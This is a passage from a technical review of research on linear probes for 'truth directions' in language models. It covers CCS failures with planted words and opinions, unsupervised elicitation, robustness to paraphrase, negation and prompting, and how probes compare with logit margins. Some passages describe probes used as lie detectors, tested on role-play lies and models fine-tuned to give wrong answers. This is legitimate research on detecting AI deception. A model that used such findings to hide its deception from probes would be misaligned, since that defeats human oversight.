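The word probe rates "positive" as true beside "Shed" and "negative" as true beside "Banana". Its output therefore flips between the two halves of a pair, which is necessary for a low loss. A simple detector for the word "Shed" would output (1, 1) whenever the word appeared, and its consistency loss would be 1. Normalisation doesn't remove the word probe's pattern. The output is 1 for half of the "positive" texts and 0 for the other half, and likewise for the "negative" texts, so both sets have a mean of ½ and subtracting it leaves the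 pattern in place.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for probes that are less than perfectly confident. With the symmetric confidence loss, replacing each probability p in a pair with 1 − p reverses the answer without changing the loss. Someone could therefore obtain any set of answers with the same loss by choosing which ones to reverse.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of these proofs. The proofs show that such probes exist as functions, but CCS can find a feature only if the model represents it as a direction in the hidden states. With a single prompt, this restriction is weak on the training data. Burns and colleagues normally had 600 training questions, or 1,200 texts, and a linear probe with 1,024 weights can fit almost any labelling of that many points unless they are specially aligned. But they usually trained on about nine prompts at once, which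 gives more than 10,000 texts, too many for a linear probe to fit most arbitrary patterns.

What CCS finds therefore depends on which features a model represents prominently, and only experiments can show whether truth is the most prominent one.

### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tried the "Banana" and "Shed" example on three models: T5, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 fine-tuned on instructions), and Chinchilla (a decoder-only model with 70 billion parameters). They trained each method from 50 random starts. On film reviews with Chinchilla, all the trained unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. In a plot of the hidden states, the reviews still separated by sentiment, but less prominently than by the added word.

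Random words at the end of a review are unlikely in practice, so another experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may detect whether the proposed answer repeats the word used for Alice's opinion, rather than represent her beliefs. Either way, it detects something other than the sentiment of the review.

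In a subtler version, the task is to identify the topic of a short passage. In the prompt's examples, Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, but she never gives an opinion on the passage being tested. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answer for companies and got other topics mostly right. Principal component analysis and clustering remained highly accurate on this task, so this failure is less general than the other two.

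The results for T5 and its fine-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL, are the most relevant to UnifiedQA. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the probes on T5. On T5-FLAN-XXL, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion in several forms to get a similarly clear effect. The added words also misled fewer probes on the fine-tuned model, though some CCS runs still found them. Fine-tuning seems to have made the right answer more prominent relative to distractions. UnifiedQA's fine-tuning also rewarded right answers, so it may have done the same, which would help explain why CCS works better on UnifiedQA than on T5. It would also mean part of the direction's strength came from fine-tuning rather than the base model.

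A final experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Instructing Chinchilla to interpret the questions literally made the unsupervised probes more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction should not affect a method that detects knowledge. This evidence is less convincing than their other results, because an instruction can change what the model computes. A model continuing a conversation about a popular myth may not evaluate whether the myth is true unless the prompt includes such an instruction.

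### How far labels help

The planted features show that CCS can miss truth, but not that truth is missing from the hidden states. In T5, the unsupervised methods were all near chance on topic classification, while logistic regression could solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues say logistic regression worked well in all of their experiments, but they report its accuracy on the training data, which overfitting can inflate.

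Labels help against planted features such as a random word. The word matches the right answer only half the time, so a supervised probe that relied on it would have a high loss. But labels can rule out a feature only if it differs from them somewhere in the training data. Plausibility matches truth in most ordinary datasets, so a supervised probe can rely on it just as CCS can. This is why Marks and Tegmark's false but probable statements are more valuable than a larger number of ordinary ones.

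Labels also reflect what the experimenter believes. If a model represented a fact that people did not know, the labels would be wrong on exactly the questions where the probe was most needed. Burns and colleagues developed CCS to avoid this problem.

Recent work on lie detection confirms that training data matters a great deal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight published probes for truth, lies and deception on answers that models gave while playing personas with false views. All eight are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. A probe trained on simple factual statements outside a chat could have trouble with the same kind of content in a conversation, so the paper adds a version trained in chat format.

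### Newer methods without labels

Interest in finding truth without labels has continued, partly with methods that don't use probes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a base model label a whole set of claims "True" or "False" so that the labels support one another. They look for labels that give a high value of

U = α × (sum of log p(label | claim, all the other labelled claims)) − number of contradictions

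The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests the labels follow one concept the model recognises. The second part penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled "True". The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise U and sometimes accepts others so that it doesn't get stuck. The model is then fine-tuned on the resulting labels.

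With Llama 3 base models, the method matched training on correct labels for both TruthfulQA and checking solutions to school maths problems. The models' zero-shot answers were often no better than guessing. When judging from a blog post whether its author is a man or a woman, the method reached 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached only 60%. These results are strong evidence that base models have usable concepts of correctness that their ordinary answers don't reveal.

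Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method had to fail. In each pair of poems, they labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better, without giving the model this rule. Accuracy was no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method finds a concept that is already prominent in the model, so it works when that concept is the one the experimenter wants.

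Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another concept is more prominent. They used Llama 3.1 base models and compared CCS, principal component analysis, several prompting methods, and a supervised probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another. The main task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem after adding an irrelevant feature to one of them at random:

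- If the prompt indicated that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points.
- If the solution had extra punctuation, most stayed within five points of their original accuracy.
- If the solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within two points.

They then used LIAR, a set of political claims labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. The probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers also failed, so labels from an easy task did not solve the problem. Unlike random words, political leaning occurs in real datasets. Schouten and Bloem similarly found that the top direction on COPA tracked pleasantness, which nobody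 had added to the data.

Canavan and colleagues got a result that is harder to explain when they trained CCS on maths solutions that were all wrong. Every "yes" text was then false and every "no" text true, so normalisation should have removed the difference between true and false along with the difference in endings. Yet CCS did at least as well as it did with balanced data. It did much worse when all the solutions were correct. The direction CCS finds may measure how convincing a solution is, which still varies among wrong solutions. Correct solutions may vary less in how convincing they are, which would explain the worse result.

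The methods also failed to signal uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no factual answer. Several methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths, but none gave much more confident scores to the maths than to the politics. Canavan and colleagues report that one prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A measure of truth should have given the political statements middling scores, while a measure of agreement or familiarity could easily give them extreme ones.

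### What UnifiedQA's probe might be tracking

The planted features do not directly explain the 2023 result for UnifiedQA. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the probes could learn the planted feature because it was present during training. Nandi and colleagues trained their probes on clean prompts, so the probes could not have learned to rely on an added sentence. They could only have learned something that accompanies right answers in ordinary questions.

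A preference for answers that repeat an earlier word is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If UnifiedQA's probe had relied only on this preference, quoting the wrong option before the question should have pushed its accuracy below 50%, as it did with every method on DeBERTa. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed at 67% or above.

Plausibility and fit are harder to exclude, because asking "What is the incorrect answer?" at the start of the prompt does not change which answer is more plausible or which one suits the original question. A probe that tracked either property would have stayed near 80%, just as one that tracked truth would.

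In several of the ten datasets, an answer counts as correct because it is plausible or fitting. The correct answer in COPA is the more plausible cause or effect, and in Story-Cloze it is the more sensible ending to a story. When a film review is followed by "positive", the answer is correct if the word suits the review. Marks and Tegmark exclude such cases from their definition of truth. Their definition excludes even "What country is Paris in? France", because it is a question followed by an answer, not a statement.

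A passage stating that Lyon is the capital of France, paired with a question asking for the capital according to the passage, would separate the three properties. "Lyon" fits the question and the passage, "Paris" is more plausible to someone who skips the passage, and "Lyon is the capital of France" is false. None of the UnifiedQA experiments separates the three like this. They support a narrower version of claim (c), in which the encoder still distinguishes answers that suit the original question from answers that don't, even when the model's own answers are mostly wrong.

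## Does the truth direction survive when the wording changes?

UnifiedQA's probe stayed accurate when researchers put one particular question in front of the prompt. This is a narrow test, and a truth direction that passes it could still fail on a paraphrase or a typo.

An experimenter can run a broader test with an old probe, trained on the original wording, or a new probe, trained on the changed wording. If the old probe still works, the direction has survived. If the old probe fails but a new one works, the hidden states still separate true from false, but along a different direction. If both probes fail, the information is either gone or in a form or place where the probe can't find it. Claim (c) holds only if the old probe works.

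### Old probes on paraphrases and longer texts

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on right and wrong answers to one set of questions and tested them on reworded answers to other questions. The result was encouraging, with an AUC of 0.926, about 7% lower than before, but the rewording was very mild. It only added a stock phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the unchanged answer.

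*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used real paraphrases and got a much worse result. In each of five models fine-tuned on wrong answers, it found an "honesty direction" with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, the AUC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.59 when the paraphrase only replaced individual words and 0.58 when the question was translated into another language and back. The direction was near chance after even the smallest change, whereas a gradual decline would be expected if distance from the original wording were the cause. It therefore probably depended on details of the training questions all along. Because it came from models trained to give wrong answers, it is weak evidence about ordinary truth directions.

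Probes also seem to be less reliable on longer text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions generalize well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer formats. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's own output is correct, and found that they deteriorated most on long outputs. Linear probes trained separately on each kind of text still did well, so the hidden states still contained the information but encoded it differently.

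### New probes on unfamiliar text

The most systematic study of new probes is by researchers at Meta and the University of Zurich. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, argue that the failure of an old probe reveals little about how robust the model's own representation is. They therefore trained new probes, over 2,000 in all, on statements they had altered in these ways:

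- adding one to five random character errors
- inserting stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
- changing the word order to "Yoda speak", as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- translating the statement into French or Spanish by machine
- negating the statement, which reverses its correct label

The statements came from True-False, a set of simple facts about topics such as cities and animals, and from three multiple-choice datasets (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA). For the multiple-choice datasets, the probe classified a question joined to one of its answer options.

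To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity. For a text with tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p(u₁) + log p(u₂ | u₁) + … + log p(u_N | u₁, …, u_N₋₁)])

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the text's perplexity is 10. Perplexity should be higher for text unlike the training data. The researchers could check this on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often a text's word sequences appear in that data, so it is a reasonable but rough substitute for measuring similarity to the training data directly.

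They used a linear probe, a small neural network, and a method called P(True), which measures the model's answers rather than its hidden states. P(True) shows the model six solved examples and a new statement, then compares the probabilities of the options "correct" and "incorrect". On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Haller and colleagues then fitted a straight line to AUC against perplexity. The table shows its slope for the neural-network probe. A negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar.

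| Model (all instruction-tuned) | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The slope is negative for every Llama and OLMo model on every dataset. The probes got worse even though they could adapt to the new text, which is strong evidence that brittleness extends beyond the answers.

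The size of the effect is harder to judge. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be lower than −1, so the unit is unclear. Comparing slopes between models is also risky, because if two models lose the same AUC but perplexity rises twice as much in one, that model's slope may be only half as steep.

Gemma's flat slopes may not indicate robustness. The linear probe on Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, but a probe that had learned nothing would also have a constant AUC. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason. Its AUC started at 0.59, so it had little room to fall. T5's apparently steady answers had the same problem.

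Comparing the hidden states with the answers is safer within a single model, because the perplexities are the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) declined faster than the neural-network probe on all four datasets, as one would expect if the representation were more robust than the answers. In the 70B model, the probe declined faster on all four. The larger model's hidden states have more dimensions, so its probes may have overfitted more, but the results don't show that the representation is generally more robust than the answers.

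A correct answer doesn't guarantee a robust representation either. On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in a standard test, the neural-network probe started with a higher AUC than on the full set, but its slope was steeper (−0.67 compared with −0.53).

Some of the measured loss could come from the choice of layer. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original text and kept it for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to process garbled text, truth might become readable at a later layer than the one they tested.

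The loss of AUC also depended on the kind of alteration. For typos, punctuation and Yoda speak, it was roughly proportional to the rise in perplexity. Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered AUC more. Translation errors may explain part of this, but the result suggests that a model can assign low perplexity to a translated sentence and still separate truth from falsehood less well than in English. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the two probes, but it reduced the AUC of P(True).

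### Why "not" confuses some probes

That result for negation is surprising because the first serious failure researchers found in truth probes was on negated statements. For *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used Meta's base model LLaMA 30b to rebuild the neural-network probes that Azaria and Mitchell introduced earlier that year. They trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also tried adding negated statements about a different topic to the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

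| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, some negations in training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Five of the six scores are below 50% when the training data contains no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements but not elsewhere. The poor results after extra training are weaker evidence. For the facts test, the training data contained only 550 negated statements, compared with about 16,000 statements from the original datasets, so a probe could largely ignore the negated ones and still fit the training data well.

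Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation that leaves room for a real truth direction. They describe the hidden state of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

Here μ is the average state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

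The product τ × p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P tracks whether the claim would be true with any "not" removed, which for these statements means whether the city is in the country.

As a two-dimensional example, let μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). For affirmative statements, the difference between the mean true and mean false states points along (1, 2), so a probe trained only on those statements would use that direction.

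| Statement | Correct label | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets the first two statements right by a wide margin and both negated ones wrong. The general direction gets all four right, even though its margins are smaller. More generally, the affirmative probe gives a true negated statement a score of

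(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

It therefore mistakes true negated statements for false ones and vice versa if t_P is longer than t_G, can't tell them apart if t_P and t_G are equally long, and classifies them correctly if t_G is longer.

Bürger and colleagues estimated a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. The general direction accurately classified affirmative and negated statements on topics absent from training, while the polarity-sensitive direction had almost zero accuracy on negated statements. They found the same two-dimensional structure in other models, including the LLaMA3-8B base model, so post-training isn't needed to produce it.

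They also built a classifier from the general direction, with corrections for polarity and sentence length, and compared it with older methods. They trained all the methods on affirmative and negated statements. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Classifier using t_G | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
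| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95 | 79 | 73 |

Logistic regression does just as well on new topics, so for simple statements, having both kinds in the training data seems to matter more than the choice of method. The role-play test includes scenes such as an estate agent being asked about a house with hidden termites. Bürger and colleagues report 94% on this test in the published version. That figure is based on only 104 clear-cut replies, but the old direction still worked even though role-play changes the format much more than inserting "not" does.

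### The balance changes from layer to layer

As described earlier, probes trained on simple facts label negated facts the wrong way round between layers 4 and 10, and correctly from the middle layers on. In 2026 experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explains at different layers. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12, both explain about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, which continues to decline.

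These figures fit the formula well. Variance grows with the square of length, so t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, as in the example, and the probe labels negated statements backwards. At layer 12 the lengths are about equal, and Bürger and colleagues found that the affirmative direction didn't separate true negated statements from false ones at that layer. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure belongs to a transitional stage of the computation and isn't a universal property of truth directions. The model may first represent the association between Paris and France and only later process the "not".

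Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers. LLaMA 30b is an early base model, whereas Poulis and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that fine-tuning can repair a base model's answers to negated statements.

The unchanged AUC that Haller and colleagues report for negation is limited evidence that the model combines a fact with the negation, because they trained a new probe on the negated statements. If every training statement contains "not", a probe can detect whether the terms go together, as Paris and France do, and reverse the sign. It would do as well as before even if the "not" had no effect on the model's representations. To show that the model combines the two, one probe has to handle both affirmative and negated statements, as in the tests by Bürger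 and colleagues. P(True), which can't reverse its sign in this way, did get worse under negation.

Inserting "not" is only one way to deny a statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses more varied denials, such as changing "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" to "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon". A probe can't classify these correctly just by detecting a particular word.

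### Asking the model for a verdict

Most studies feed the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple, negated and paired facts, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost at right angles to those found with bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements lost a great deal of AUC at some layers when tested on prompted simple and negated facts. They did consistently worse on statements that require counting, and the loss on arithmetic was more moderate. But directions found with differently worded requests for a judgement were very similar to one another, so the exact wording seems to matter much less than whether the prompt asks for a judgement at all.

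The control experiments suggest that the shift needs both a request for a judgement and a cue to reply. When the researchers kept the opening question but removed "Answer:", the direction moved back close to the one for bare statements. Meaningless text before the statement, with "Answer:" still at the end, also changed the direction, but less than a request for a judgement did. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. At the cue to reply, the hidden state may represent the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to produce rather than a property of the statement it has just processed.

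Some truth directions generalized better with instructions. At layer 25, instructions raised the average AUC of a probe trained on one-step sums from 0.96 to 1.00 on the three kinds of factual statement. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred poorly without instructions but reached 0.96 with them.

No instruction restored probe performance on statements that require more work. For statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", a new probe on bare statements had an AUC of nearly 1. With three cities, the AUC fell sharply, nearly to the level already reported for five. Putting facts into a sentence that requires counting makes their truth harder for a probe to detect, even though the model can identify each city's country.

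### More plausible falsehoods

All these tests depend on how the false statements were made. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, point out that random substitution gives absurd results, such as a zebra that flies. For each true statement, they had the model under test score every possible replacement. They kept a fact only if the model ranked the true version among the most probable tenth, and accepted a false version only if its perplexity was less than 10% higher than the true version's. For example, random substitution had replaced tantalum's chemical symbol, Ta, with Cs, and the new method replaced it with Tm.

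The table shows percent accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, always on a topic absent from training. The old probe was trained with the random falsehoods and the new probe with the plausible ones.

| Topic | Random falsehoods, old probe | Plausible falsehoods, old probe | Plausible falsehoods, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Inventions | 88.5 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Elements | 70.1 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
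| Animals | 78.8 | 58.4 | 63.2 |
| Companies | 86.7 | 77.7 | 82.7 |

The old probe's average accuracy falls from 83% to 74%, and a new probe reaches only 77%. Most of the loss therefore comes from harder falsehoods rather than a change of direction. Part of the earlier accuracy must have come from detecting implausible text, but the old probe still does far better than chance on most topics.

Probes performed much worse on sentences the model had written itself. Servedio and colleagues asked Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. One set of answers named both Arthur and Lancelot as Guinevere's husband. Even new probes averaged only 55% to 60% accuracy. The wording was natural and familiar, so unfamiliar text can't be the cause. But the questions were chosen because the model answered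 them inconsistently, so it may have had no settled information for a probe to find. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of the models' knowledge than about the effect of rewording.

### Which changes the direction survives

The old direction usually survives a change of topic or a stock phrase before the answer. It also survives the insertion of "not" if the probe reads a late enough layer or was trained on both affirmative and negated statements. It is unreliable in long texts and after a request for a verdict. Evidence on ordinary paraphrase, which matters most for claim (c), is limited and mixed. Typos, scrambled word order and translation weaken even new probes, so the representation itself is brittle to these changes.

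The prompt that ruined UnifiedQA's answers is a small change by this standard, because it only adds a question to the original text. A probe that ignores the added question, "What is the incorrect answer?", passes the UnifiedQA test. Ignoring part of the text can therefore look like robustness in that experiment, though it looks like a defect when a probe ignores "not" and fails on negated statements.

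## Do hidden states hold more than the model's own answer probabilities?

The 2023 experiment compared a probe with the answers that UnifiedQA chose. A chosen answer contains very little information, since a model answers "yes" whether it gives that word a probability of 51% or 99%. If a probe beats the answers, the extra information might therefore also be available from the model's output probabilities, without a probe. To show that the hidden states hold more than those probabilities, the probe has to beat the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for its two answer words.

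### How a model can rank well and always answer yes

If a model can answer only YES or NO, its margin is

m = logit of YES − logit of NO = u·h

Here h is the hidden state after the last layer, and u is the difference between the weights that turn h into the two logits. The margin m is therefore the score of a linear probe with a direction learned during the model's training. The model answers YES when m is above 0.

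The threshold offset measures how far the margins as a group lie from that switching point:

threshold offset = mean of m / standard deviation of m

Suppose a model's margins are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 6.93 for true statements, a mean of 5.21 for false ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If half of the statements are true, the combined margins have a mean of 6.07 and a standard deviation of 1.32, so the offset is 4.6. A random true statement has a higher margin than a random false one 89% of the time. But the false statements' mean is more than five standard deviations above 0, so the model answers YES every time and gets 50% right. If the threshold were 6.07 instead of 0, it would get about 80% right.

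The margin is computed from the hidden state, and the answer from the margin, so each step can lose information but can't add any. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this loss in models that answer questions about images. They asked the models whether a picture contained a certain object, and trained probes to recover other facts about the picture. Probes on the hidden states recovered almost all of these facts, including the colours of background objects. Probes on the two logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly recovered facts that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture.

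An ideal probe on the last layer would always do at least as well as the margin, so a small lead for the probe isn't surprising. The size of the lead matters, and comparing the probe with the model's chosen answers can greatly exaggerate it. For example, in the 2026 paper *Interpretability without actionability*, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But an AUC and a detection rate measure different things. A margin with an AUC of 0.982 could also catch only 45.1% of the hazards if the threshold were slightly above the average hazard's margin.

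### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme offset in a real model. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a candidate conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, which usually made a positive claim negative or a negative claim positive.

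Villuri and colleagues tested the model on 1,200 problems built from 30 logical structures. It answered YES to all of them, but its margins still had an AUC of 0.887, with an offset of 4.6. A linear probe on a middle layer reached an AUC of 0.964. They always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data.

They then fitted a single threshold to the margins, again testing it on structures they had not used for fitting. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires no labels, worked equally well. The invented margins above predict nearly the same improvement in accuracy because they have the same offset as this model's margins and almost the same AUC.

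The table gives the results by model size. Free-form accuracy scores the answer the model writes, while forced-choice accuracy compares only the logits for YES and NO.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
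| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's lead nearly disappears in the larger models. The 8B model's low free-form score has another cause: in 113 cases it wrote neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these responses as wrong.

In the smallest model, moving the threshold recovered 31 of the 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the model's answers and that of the probe, which was 89.8% accurate. The probe also kept a small advantage in the 4B model. It correctly judged 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged, but its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, so it also misjudged about 30 that the model got right.

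Showing the smallest model four solved examples had much the same effect as moving the threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, but the AUC of the margins rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve. Reasoning therefore seems to improve the model's judgement, while the examples mostly correct a bias towards YES.

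Both the probe and the margin may reflect more than logical validity. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusions without their premises, and it still had an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the edited conclusions sounded less plausible. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, this probe's AUC fell to 0.592, while the probe with access to the premises reached 0.915. Some of the signal must therefore come from comparing the conclusion with its premises.

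### Wording can move the threshold or reverse the ranking

Villuri and colleagues also tested whether offsets explain prompt sensitivity. They gave five models every combination of three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, which made 120 configurations. Across the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the size of the offset grew, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean that every increase in offset came with a fall in accuracy. Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was close to 50% however well the margins ranked the conclusions.

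Some of this correlation could reflect differences between strong and weak models, but results within a single model avoid that problem. Fitting a threshold for each configuration reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022, so most of its prompt sensitivity came from the offset. This fits the earlier finding that calibration removed most of UnifiedQA's extra sensitivity.

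However, the threshold has to be adjusted to the prompt's phrasing. When Villuri and colleagues used a threshold from one phrasing on another, the 0.6B model's accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but only 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the AUC of Qwen3-4B's margins fell to 0.03. The margins ranked an invalid conclusion above a valid one 97% of the time, so they contained almost all the information needed for the right answers, but with the sign reversed, which changing the threshold can't fix. Villuri and colleagues attribute the failure to the link between the verdict and the symbols.

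The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, already had an offset before post-training. Its base version also answered YES to nearly everything, with a margin AUC of 0.91 and an offset of 2.6. The base 4B model had an offset of −0.2 and was 91.4% accurate. The 0.6B model's offset was larger after post-training, but Villuri and colleagues used different prompt formats for the base and post-trained versions, so it isn't clear that training caused the increase.

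### Three possible reasons for answers at chance

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the margin with a probe can help to identify the reason.

| Case | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Using the hidden states |
| Undetected | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

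The last case doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a linear probe can miss information that the model represents nonlinearly.

Villuri and colleagues built a second task to check that their probes wouldn't detect a verdict when the model had none. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position. Every wrong position is the right answer to another item, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither did much better than chance.

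On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Both scores are modest, but the probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than on the logic problems. The margin was 0.087 above chance and the probe 0.204, so the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. This weakens Villuri and colleagues' general conclusion that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the logits, which was true for their logic problems but not for the one spatial task on which the small model had partial success.

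### Evidence for a larger gap

Recalling obscure facts seems to produce a much larger gap. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. For any method of scoring answers, they defined the model's knowledge of a question as

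K = number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher / number of right–wrong pairs

K is computed separately for each question and involves no threshold. A constant preference for "True" therefore can't lower it.

They compared a linear probe with three scores based on the model's output probabilities. The first was the probability of the model writing the answer, and the second adjusted this for the answer's length. The third, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. No person or product appeared in both the probe's training and test questions, so the probe couldn't simply learn the tested facts from its labels.

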